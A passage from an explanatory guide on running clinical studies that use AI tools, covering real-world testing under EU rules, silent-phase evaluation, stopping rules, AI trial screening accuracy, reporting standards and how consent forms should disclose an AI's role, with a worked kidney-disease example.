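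A university that builds a model only to study how kidney disease develops can rely on the first exemption. A company that tests a prototype on old records can rely on the second, but it needs another legal basis once it tests the prototype on patients in working clinics. Commercial software that recruits for drug trials is harder to classify because it serves both research and business. Osborne Clarke's *Medical devices, diagnostics and pharma win concessions in EU Digital Omnibus proposal* (2025) reports that the European Commission promised clearer guidance on both exemptions, including their use in developing drugs and devices. Investigators should check for that guidance before relying on either exemption.

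Article 60 is the legal basis for real-world testing. It originally covered only Annex III uses, but the European Union's July 2026 amendment extended it to medical devices and other products. The maker must submit a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority for approval and register the test. Testing can last six months and be extended once for six more. People must be able to reverse or disregard the system's outputs.

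According to Mishcon de Reya, participants give informed consent, and the maker must tell them how to ask for an output to be reversed or disregarded. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and ask for their personal data to be deleted. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60* adds that the authorities can inspect the test without notice. The maker must report any serious incident and either reduce the danger immediately or suspend the test.

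Device law still applies alongside Article 60, so the maker of an uncertified tool may also need approval for a clinical investigation under the Medical Devices Regulation. National law may also require an ethics review. Article 60 applies only before a system goes on the market or into service, so it doesn't cover a hospital's study of a certified tool within its intended use. A year is long enough to learn whether the kidney tool finds disease, but too short to learn whether finding it early prevents kidney failure.

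### From silent running to a trial

Eto, Miller and Lifson (2026) propose matching the depth of review to an AI project's maturity and its potential effect on people. Their framework is not independent of the MRCT Center's toolkit, because Eto and Lifson served on the task force behind the toolkit and its three stages (discovery, translation and deployment) come from their earlier work. The approach is still sensible, because a committee can approve one stage and ask for its results before allowing the next.

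In a silent phase, the tool runs on live records and stores its outputs, but nobody treating the patients can see them. Researchers then compare the outputs with what proved to be true. This reveals problems that may not show up in old data, such as missing results or a laboratory's change of units, without exposing patients to wrong advice.

A silent phase, in which the treating team doesn't see the tool's outputs, also creates an ethical problem. If the tool detects something urgent, the researchers may have information that could save a patient while her doctor doesn't. The protocol should say which outputs would justify alerting the treating team and who would examine them. For a tool that predicts sepsis, a clinician outside the treating team could review the highest scores immediately. Releasing every score would end the silent phase, and most might be false alarms. If nobody can review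 the outputs in time, the researchers should use recorded cases instead.

Supervised use is meant to show how clinicians react to the tool, which a silent phase cannot do. A small number of clinicians see the outputs, and a second person checks each output before it affects a participant. The team looks for misunderstandings, ignored warnings and extra work, and fixes these problems before a larger trial begins.

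The trial needs stopping rules written before anyone sees the results. A data and safety monitoring board, independent of the investigators, usually applies them because it can compare the treatment groups while the investigators remain unaware of who received what. For an AI study, the board should include someone who can read the software's logs.

Suppose software adjusts insulin doses in a trial. The investigators expect 1% of participants to have a severe fall in blood sugar and would consider 5% unacceptable. They plan to pause after the first 100 participants if too many have had one:

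| Pause at | Chance of pausing if the true rate is 1% | Chance of pausing if the true rate is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more participants | 8% | 88% |
| 4 or more participants | 2% | 74% |

The lower threshold will interrupt safe trials more often, but it makes a dangerous trial much less likely to continue. Three is the better choice here because a pause only delays the trial. The board should also review any death or coma immediately, without waiting for the hundredth participant.

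When AI also collects the safety data, the board may not learn about reactions that the software misses. If it misses half of the severe ones, the board may see too few to reach its threshold. Staff should read a random sample of records in which the software found nothing, and participants need a direct way to report symptoms to a person.

### How often AI screening is wrong

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation–Enabled GPT-4 for Clinical Trial Screening* (Unlu et al., 2024) reports a test of AI screening for a heart failure trial at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston. The software, RECTIFIER, found relevant passages in patients' notes and used GPT-4 to judge whether each patient met the entry criteria. Unlu and colleagues compared the decisions of the software and the study staff with an expert clinician's reading of the notes for 1,894 patients.

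RECTIFIER had a sensitivity of 92.3% and a specificity of 93.9%, against 90.1% and 83.6% for the staff. Applied to an invented group of 1,000 patients, 200 of them eligible, those rates give:

| | RECTIFIER | Study staff |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible patients wrongly excluded | 15 | 20 |
| Ineligible patients wrongly passed | 49 | 131 |

The software did at least as well as people on both errors, so a committee has little reason to require manual screening by default. But the study covered one trial at one hospital group and treated the notes as correct. If a note wrongly listed a patient's drug as stopped, the software and the expert could make the same mistake. The overall rates also don't show whether the 15 excluded patients had something in common, such as records from clinics that write short notes.

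In a randomised trial of 4,476 patients published in *JAMA* in 2025, AI-assisted screening found 20.4% of patients eligible and led to 35 enrolments, compared with 12.7% and 19 enrolments for manual screening over the same period. These figures support using AI-assisted screening to speed up recruitment, but they don't show which eligible patients it wrongly excluded.

Most trials already have a person check the patients the software proposes, since someone must speak to them before they join. Exclusions need a separate check. In the example, RECTIFIER would exclude about 766 people, 15 of them wrongly, so a random sample of 100 would contain only about two mistakes. Staff will find more mistakes by first reading the records of people who failed a single criterion, had missing data or fell close to a cut-off. They still need a random sample, with extra records from small groups, to catch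 errors that nobody expected.

### Keeping the tool the same

If a tool changes halfway through a trial, the result averages the effects of two versions, and hospitals may not be able to buy either one later. The simplest safeguard is to freeze the version, including the model, the inputs, the threshold and, for a language model, the written instructions it receives. A team using a supplier's online model should get the supplier's written promise to keep that version available until the trial ends.

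Some changes are unavoidable, because a security fault may need fixing or a supplier may withdraw a model. Some tools are also designed to keep learning from new data. The MRCT Center advises committees to ask for limits on such changes, a schedule for checking performance, and a point at which the study goes back to the committee or reverts to an earlier model that worked. The investigators should test each new version on stored cases before participants encounter it, record the date of the switch, and report results for each version separately.

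### What the protocol and the report must state

Two standards from 2020 cover trials of AI. SPIRIT-AI says what the protocol should contain, and CONSORT-AI does the same for the published report. Both ask for:

- the tool's intended use and version;
- how the team obtains the input data and handles poor or missing data;
- what the output is and how it contributes to decisions;
- how people interact with the tool and what skills they need;
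- how the team identifies and analyses errors;
- whether others can get access to the tool or its code.

DECIDE-AI (2022) is for small, early studies in live clinical use, so it suits the supervised stage. It also covers users' experience and any changes to the tool during the study. STARD-AI (2025) is a better fit for a silent phase that measures diagnostic accuracy. The parent standards for trials have newer editions, SPIRIT 2025 and CONSORT 2025, but the AI extensions were written for the older editions. Investigators should use the new editions together with the AI items, and check the EQUATOR Network, which lists reporting standards, for later extensions.

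Trials do not always follow these standards. In 2024, Martindale and colleagues examined 65 randomised trials of AI and found that the median trial reported 90% of the CONSORT-AI items. The items often left out included the software version, which is needed to repeat a study or apply its result.

The AI extensions also cover trials in which AI is part of the intervention. A drug trial that uses AI only for recruitment could follow the ordinary standard and barely mention the software. Its report should still give the software's version, the number of people it excluded and the results of the human check, so that readers know whom the drug was not tested on.

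### A drug trial that recruits through the kidney tool

Suppose researchers want to test a drug for early kidney disease. They plan to run the kidney tool on the records of 10,000 adults, offer the confirmatory test to everyone it flags, and invite those whose test confirms the disease to join the trial.

This is research, since the aim is to learn about a drug for use elsewhere. The committee should review the tool as part of the study because it determines who hears about the trial and who learns that she may be ill, even though it does not treat anyone and the investigators may call it administrative. Under the Common Rule's definition, all 10,000 people are participants in the screening, though only those who join the trial face the drug's risks. Their doctors are not participants unless the team studies how they respond to the flags.

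The drug needs separate permission from FDA. If FDA treats the tool as a device in this study, the exemption for diagnostic devices probably applies because of the confirmatory test. The maker sells the tool to help general practitioners find disease, not to recruit for trials, so the investigators should ask the maker whether it supports using the tool for recruitment and has any evidence for that use.

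At a prevalence of 10%, about half of the 1,750 people flagged would have a test they did not need, which is a modest risk. A more serious risk is that the team treats people only as potential recruits. Anyone whose confirmatory test is positive must promptly get the result and a referral, even if they do not qualify for the trial or do not want to join.

The tool would also miss 150 people with the disease, and it misses younger people more often. If the mix of ages matches that in the maker's test, people under 40 will make up 10% of those with the disease but only 6.8% of those the tool finds. To raise that share to 10%, the researchers would have to find about 30 more people under 40 by other means. They could accept referrals from doctors and offer the test to younger patients with diabetes or high blood pressure, whatever the tool's estimate.

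A silent phase would show whether these figures hold locally. Suppose all 1,750 flagged patients and a random 500 of the 8,250 unflagged patients take the test, and all receive the same invitation so that nobody can tell who was flagged. If 9 of the 500 have the disease, about 150 of the 8,250 probably do. But with so few cases, the tool's true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 75% to 93%. The committee should ask for a larger sample of unflagged patients if the trial's conclusions will depend on the tool's sensitivity.

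During supervised use, a research nurse would check the record behind every flag before inviting anyone, which should catch some misfiled results. The protocol could then include this invented paragraph:

> The study uses version 3.2 of the kidney tool to select patients for a confirmatory test. The model, inputs and threshold will not change during recruitment unless the ethics committee approves. A research nurse checks every flagged record before sending an invitation. Each month, a doctor who cannot see the tool's output reviews 100 unflagged records, half of them from patients under 40, and may offer the test to any patient whose record is reviewed. General practitioners may also refer unflagged patients. The team will pause invitations if required data stop arriving or if fewer than 40% of the last 300 confirmatory tests in flagged patients are positive. The safety board will receive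 recruitment figures by age, sex and ethnicity every three months.

The safety board would apply separate stopping rules to the drug. A fault in the recruitment software is a reason to pause invitations, but people already taking the drug should continue unless the fault let in someone for whom the drug is unsafe.

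## Writing the consent form for a study that uses AI

Even if investigators describe the kidney tool exactly in their protocol, participants may know nothing about it because they read the consent form instead. Many consent forms barely mention the AI.

### What forms now disclose

*Informed Consent Disclosures and Minimum Requirements in AI Clinical Trials* (Su, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) examined the consent forms of 114 trials involving AI. The team searched ClinicalTrials.gov in June 2025 because no other trial registry makes consent forms public. Two reviewers independently screened the records for any use of AI, and the team excluded trials whose forms had too many gaps or redactions to assess.

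The researchers compared what each form disclosed with standards from the World Health Organization and the US National Institutes of Health. They also measured how hard each form was to read and recorded what it told participants about their data. They rated the AI in each trial from 1 to 3 on autonomy, departure from standard care, interaction with patients and clinical risk. On the combined score, 62 trials were low risk, 49 medium and 3 high.

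| What the form told participants | Forms, out of 114 |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the type or use of AI | 66 (58%) |
| Nothing about risks | 21 (18%) |
| That there were no additional risks | 42 (37%) |
| An operational or technical risk | 3 (3%) |
| Nothing about where researchers would store data | 40 (35%) |
| Nothing about future use of data | 52 (46%) |
| Nothing about what happens to data after withdrawal | 51 (45%) |
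| A choice about data after withdrawal | 4 (4%) |

Su and colleagues rated each AI's autonomy but did not report how many forms disclosed it. The nearest figure is the 58% in the first row, which combines a minor omission, not telling participants that the software is a neural network, with a serious one, not telling them what it does. Only 34 registry entries left out the AI method, so in at least 32 trials the investigators had described the AI to the registry but not to participants.

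A form counted as brief if it had fewer than 15,000 characters, about ten minutes' reading. It counted as readable if it scored below 13 on the SMOG index, which estimates the years of schooling a reader needs. Only 16 forms (14%) met both criteria, and most of the others were short enough but too difficult. The problem extends beyond AI studies. *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms* (2026) describes research forms in general as long, legalistic and suited to an 11th-grade reader (age 16 or 17).

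Su and colleagues report that consent forms for riskier trials tended to be harder to read, but the correlation was not statistically significant and only three trials were high risk.

The forms on the registry may differ from the ones participants signed, and staff may have explained the AI in person. The sample may also under-represent trials that companies fund alone, because federal rules require posting a consent form only for trials that a federal agency conducts or supports.

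### The proposed minimum requirements

Su and colleagues propose a checklist called MRIC-AI, short for Minimum Requirements for Informed Consent in AI-Related Clinical Trials. Three medical experts and one lawyer rated its requirements from 1 to 5. The requirements on data had the highest average rating (4.9), and those on readability had the lowest (3.7). The paper refers to 15 requirements, but the checklist has 17 entries.

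Su and colleagues relied on expert opinion and did not test the checklist on participants. This matters little for entries that restate a legal duty, but entries meant to improve participants' understanding need evidence that they work.

| Requirement | Support for it |
|---|---|
| State the AI's type, role and autonomy | The Common Rule covers role and autonomy as part of the procedures; no evidence that naming the type helps |
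| Describe any departure from standard care | Common Rule, under experimental procedures and alternatives |
| Explain any interaction between patient and AI | Common Rule, under procedures |
| Give clinical, privacy and algorithmic risks as much prominence as benefits | Common Rule requires both risks and benefits; equal prominence untested |
| Put benefits in context, so that nobody mistakes research for treatment | A sound aim, but no tested wording |
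| Admit uncertainties and describe monitoring | Common Rule partly covers uncertainties; value of the monitoring details untested |
| Keep the form to 15,000 characters | Follows from an assumed limit of ten minutes, which lacks evidence |
| Reach a SMOG score of 13 or lower, or 10 for high-risk trials | SMOG measures the text, not understanding; these cut-offs lack evidence |
| Include a visual aid that people have shown they understand | The test would supply the evidence; only one of the 114 forms had a visual aid explaining the AI |
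| Offer layered or interactive consent where feasible | Some support from other digital settings, none from AI trials |
| Specify data types, storage, access and retention | Common Rule requires a statement on confidentiality; the level of detail rests on opinion |
| Explain what happens to data after withdrawal, and offer a choice | Common Rule partly covers the first; the choice may be impossible after training |
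| Disclose future use of data and how consent for it works | Common Rule, for identifiable data |
| Cite legal protections in plain language | No evidence that this helps |
| Promise updates if the AI changes | Common Rule, where a change amounts to a significant new finding |
| Provide several ways to ask questions | Common Rule requires a contact; no evidence that several work better |
| Train staff to explain AI | Sensible, but no evidence on which training works |

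The readability target is too lenient. SMOG counts long words, meaning those with three or more syllables, and a score of 13 allows about three per sentence. Rutgers' *AI in Human Subjects Research* (2025), a guide with sample wording for consent forms, recommends a sixth-grade level. On the SMOG scale, that level allows about one long word every four sentences, and "artificial intelligence" contains two. Investigators can come close to that level by defining "AI" once and then writing "the tool".

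The consent form should explain what the AI does. The type of AI belongs in the protocol, because it is mainly useful to the investigators. According to guidance from the University of Michigan, knowing the type can help researchers describe the study and anticipate its risks. But participants can consent without knowing how a model works, as some of the writers Blackman and Veerapen reviewed argue.

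### What participants must learn

The Common Rule, available in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, requires researchers to give people the information that a reasonable person would want, which is similar to the patient-based test for treatment. A form that covers every item on the legal list can still fail this requirement if it hides the AI's role. The form must also open with a short summary of the key information. *FDA issues Draft Guidance on Key Information in Informed Consent* reports that FDA proposed the same rule for the studies it regulates, but FDA's regulations did not yet contain it in June 2026.

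The form must explain the study's purpose and procedures, and identify any that are experimental. For AI, this means telling participants what the software decides and who can overrule it. Sample wording from the University of Kentucky refers to "some tasks" that AI tools may support and promises that qualified researchers will review the outcomes. A participant reading this would not learn whether the AI sets her drug dose or sorts her questionnaire. Researchers need to adapt the wording, as the university tells them to. They should also promise only the review they have planned. In the kidney trial, staff check only a sample of the unflagged records, so "we check everything the AI does" would be false.

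The section on foreseeable risks should state how often the tool has been wrong and for which patients. A warning that "AI can make mistakes" doesn't help people decide whether to take part, because it is true of every tool. If the study is meant to measure the error rate, the form can give the best earlier figure, say which patients it came from, and state that the rate in this study is unknown. The required elements cover risks to the participant, not the group harms that worried SACHRP, but investigators can still tell participants if the tool works less well for people like them, since that group harm is also a risk to the individual.

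The form must disclose any appropriate alternative procedures or treatments that might benefit the participant. If a trial tests software that sets insulin doses, the alternative is to have a doctor set them outside the trial. Rutgers suggests telling participants that they can ask for a non-AI alternative at any time, but the study must be able to provide one. A trial that compares AI dosing with a doctor's dosing usually cannot let people switch groups and stay in the comparison.

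To understand how confidential their data will be, participants need to know whether an outside company will receive their records, how long it will keep them, and whether it will train its own models on them. Rutgers holds the principal investigator responsible for checking the company's terms before claiming that data are anonymous. For studies subject to FDA's consent rules (eCFR's *Informed Consent of Human Subjects*), the form must also include a statement that FDA may inspect the records.

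If the study collects identifiable data, the Common Rule requires the form to say either that researchers might remove identifiers and reuse the data without asking again, or that they will not. SACHRP wanted forms to disclose the remaining risk that someone could re-identify participants. The rule on disclosing commercial profit applies only to biological samples, so it would not cover a company that sells a model trained on participants' records. Rutgers and the University of Kentucky suggest disclosing that possibility anyway, and a reasonable person would probably want to know.

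Participants should learn whether the AI may change during the study. The Common Rule provides for telling them, where appropriate, about significant new findings that may affect their willingness to continue. These would include the discovery that a new version misses twice as many cases, but not a security fix that leaves the results unchanged.

A consent form cannot ask participants to give up legal rights or release anyone from liability for negligence. Committees should also read the terms of service of any app that participants have to use, because the company may have put such a waiver there.

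### Withdrawing data from a trained model

Participants can leave a study at any time, but researchers may not be able to remove a participant's data from a model already trained on it. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model a little for each batch of records, so no separate part of the finished model corresponds to one person. Deleting a participant's record does not undo its effect on those numbers. The surest remedy is to retrain the model without that person's data, which may be expensive and does not change copies that other people already have.

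Rutgers offers the sentence "Once used to train AI, data typically cannot be withdrawn". It is honest but leaves out when the participant loses the choice. A better form gives a date, as in this invented example:

> We will start training the software on 1 June. If you leave before then, we will not use your data for training. If you leave later, we will not use your data to train new versions, but we cannot remove its effect on versions we have already trained.

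In Su and colleagues' sample, 30 forms promised to destroy data after a participant withdrew, and 29 said researchers would keep using the data they had already collected. A promise to destroy data is misleading if the data have already trained a model that stays in use. It can also conflict with FDA's policy for drug trials, under which investigators keep data collected before a participant left, because removing those data could hide a drug's harms.

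None of this arises in the kidney trial, because its frozen tool does not learn from participants, and the form should tell them so.

### AI behind the scenes

AI may also check data for gaps, transcribe interviews or help to write the consent form. San Diego State University's *Using AI in Human Subjects Research* requires the consent document to explain how the study will use AI. In *When Should We Tell Research Participants About AI?*, Wagner (2025) sees a stronger duty to disclose AI that drives decisions, such as who is eligible or what dose participants get, than AI that supports the process. Wagner runs a company that sells AI tools to research sites, but his distinction matches Mello and colleagues' reasoning about patients.

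He also advises disclosing when in doubt, because he sees minimal risk in saying too much. That advice is too simple, since many forms are already hard to read. A form should mention AI if the AI affects who can join, what treatment they get or whether anyone notices their side effects, or if an outside company receives their data. Transcription software on a hospital's own computer may need one line. The form doesn't need to mention a program that corrected its grammar, provided that a person checked the result.

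The form cannot help people whom recruitment software wrongly excludes, because they never see it. A public notice on the trial's website, with a way to ask for a manual check, would reach at least a few of them.

### When a committee waives consent

Under the Common Rule, an ethics committee can waive consent if it finds that all of these conditions hold:

- The research carries no more than minimal risk.
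- The researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver.
- If it uses identifiable data, they could not practicably do it with data in another form.
- The waiver will not harm people's rights or welfare.
- Where appropriate, the researchers will give people relevant information afterwards.

FDA published the same conditions for the studies it regulates in December 2023. SACHRP expected most AI research on existing records to qualify, if it needed full Common Rule review at all. But it worried that people would never learn how others had used their records. A committee should ask why seeking consent is impracticable and not just inconvenient. A good answer might be that the records are ten years old and many addresses are out of date.

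Broad consent is advance permission to store and reuse data in future studies. If someone has refused it, the committee cannot waive consent for that storage or reuse. A team using hospital records therefore has to find the people who refused and remove their records before training a model.

Under a separate Common Rule provision for recruitment, a committee may let investigators search identifiable records for eligible people without consent. This would cover running the kidney tool on 10,000 records to decide whom to invite, but the team would need a waiver to use the same records to measure the tool's accuracy. FDA's consent rules have no equivalent provision, and because this is a drug trial, the investigators should ask the committee whether the search also needs a waiver under those rules. The team must still ask for consent from everyone who takes the drug, or who takes the confirmatory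 test for the study.

A waiver removes the duty to ask permission, but the hospital can still inform people. It could add a sentence about research to the notice it already sends about the kidney tool.

### Emergency research

Suppose researchers want to test software that recommends drug doses during cardiac arrest. The patient is unconscious, and there is no time to find her family. FDA allows research without consent in such cases only if the situation is life-threatening, existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and the research offers the participant a prospect of direct benefit.

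The second of these requirements may be the hardest for AI studies to meet. Software that only helps staff give a proven treatment faster may not qualify unless the researchers can show that current methods give unsatisfactory results. They could gather evidence of a likely benefit by testing the software on recorded cases and in a silent phase.

The researchers must consult the community beforehand, announce the study and its risks, and publish the results afterwards. An independent committee must monitor the data. During the study, the team must try to reach a legal representative in the time available. If they can't, they must give a family member the chance to object. As soon as possible, staff must tell the participant or her family that she was enrolled in the study and can leave it.

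At the community meetings, researchers should explain what the software recommends, whether staff can refuse its advice, and which patients it was tested on. If its developers tested it on few women, people need to hear this before the study begins, because no participant will be able to ask at the time.

### AI that explains the study

Researchers have begun to use language models to write or explain consent forms. *AI meets informed consent* examines the use of GPT-4 to explain cancer trials to patients, using forms from ClinicalTrials.gov. *Transforming Informed Consent Generation Using Large Language Models* (2025) evaluates whether Mistral 8x22B can draft forms that are easier to read, understand and act on.

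Wagner cites a study that rated consent forms on actionability, or how clearly a text tells readers what they can do. AI-generated forms scored 100% and conventional forms scored 0%. He also describes a hospital system that used ChatGPT-4 to lower the reading level of its surgical consent form from grade 12.6 to grade 6.7. He mentions another study, of 798 federally funded trials, in which each extra grade level in the form was associated with a 16% higher dropout rate. Harder forms may not be the cause, because complicated trials may have both harder forms and more dropouts.

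These scores describe the text, not what participants understood. A person can easily read a simple form and still wrongly believe that the drug is known to work. The scores also don't measure how often a chatbot gives participants wrong answers. This is the greater danger, because a committee can't check those answers before participants see them, as it can with a drafted form.

The rules on spoken consent could be a model for chatbots that explain a study. When staff explain a study aloud and the participant signs only a short form, the committee must approve a written summary of what they will say, and a witness must be present. A committee could similarly require a chatbot to answer only from approved passages and to show the relevant passage with each answer. Questions about the participant's own health should go to a person, and staff should read a sample of the conversations each week.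 Before recruitment, the team should also ask the chatbot questions that the approved text does not answer, to see whether it makes something up.

To learn whether the chatbot helps, researchers could randomly give it to half of the people considering the study, then ask everyone what the study's AI decides, what the risks are and how to leave. Until a test shows that it helps, a chatbot should add to the conversation with staff, not replace it.

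### Rewriting a vague sentence

Suppose the first draft of the kidney trial's form contains the sentence "AI may be used to assist your care." The reader cannot tell whether anyone is using AI, what it does or who checks it. The word "care" also hides that this is research.

Michigan State University's *Navigating the IRB Process for Generative AI Research* (2025) describes a similar problem in a real study. The researcher had written "Your responses may be analyzed using AI-based tools." After a review by the university's information technology staff, she or he named ChatGPT and its maker, and added that no identifying information would go into it. The kidney trial's form needs more than that, because its AI affects who gets a medical test. This invented paragraph is for people whom the team invites to take that test:

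> We are testing a new drug for early kidney disease. To find people who may have the disease, we used an artificial intelligence (AI) tool, which is software that looks for patterns in health records. The tool picked out your record. A research nurse, who could have rejected the tool's choice, also checked your record, and we would now like to offer you a kidney test. About half of the people the tool picks do not have kidney disease. It also misses about 15 out of 100 people who do have it, and we know less about how well it works in people under 40. The kidney test, not the tool, will show whether you have the disease. A doctor will tell you the result even if you do not join the drug study. If you join, the tool will not affect which treatment or dose you get. We do not plan to change the tool during the study, but we will tell you if we learn something new that could affect your choice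 to stay. The tool will not learn from your data, and we will not send your record to its maker. You can say no or leave at any time, and your normal care will stay the same. If you leave, we will collect nothing more about you, but we must keep the data we already have. You can also ask your own doctor about a kidney test without joining the study. If you have questions about the tool or find a mistake in your record, you can call [number].

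| Sentence | What it does |
|---|---|
| "We are testing…" | Gives the purpose of the research |
| "To find people…" | Discloses the AI and explains the term |
| "The tool picked out…" | Explains what the AI decided |
| "A research nurse…" | Identifies who could overrule it |
| "About half…" | Gives the share of wrong flags |
| "It also misses…" | Gives the share of missed cases, and the group with the least evidence |
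| "The kidney test…" | Separates the tool's estimate from a diagnosis |
| "A doctor will…" | Promises the result to people who do not join |
| "If you join…" | Sets the limit of the AI's role |
| "We do not plan…" | Covers changes and new findings |
| "The tool will not learn…" | Rules out training and sharing with the maker |
| "You can say no…" | Makes clear that taking part is voluntary |
| "If you leave…" | Explains what happens to the data |
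| "You can also ask…" | Offers an alternative outside the study |
| "To ask about…" | Provides a contact and a way to correct errors |

The first four sentences belong in the summary at the start of the form, and the rest can go under their usual headings. The figures assume that 10% of the patients have undiagnosed kidney disease, so the team should replace these figures with results from the silent phase.

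The paragraph has a SMOG score of about 5 because its only words with three or more syllables are "artificial" and "intelligence". The formula is unreliable for such a short text, and a low score doesn't prove that anyone understands the paragraph. As with the hospital's notice, the investigators should try it on a few patients first, and they should ask whether being picked means they have kidney disease. Anyone who answers yes may agree to the test, or even the drug, for the wrong reason.
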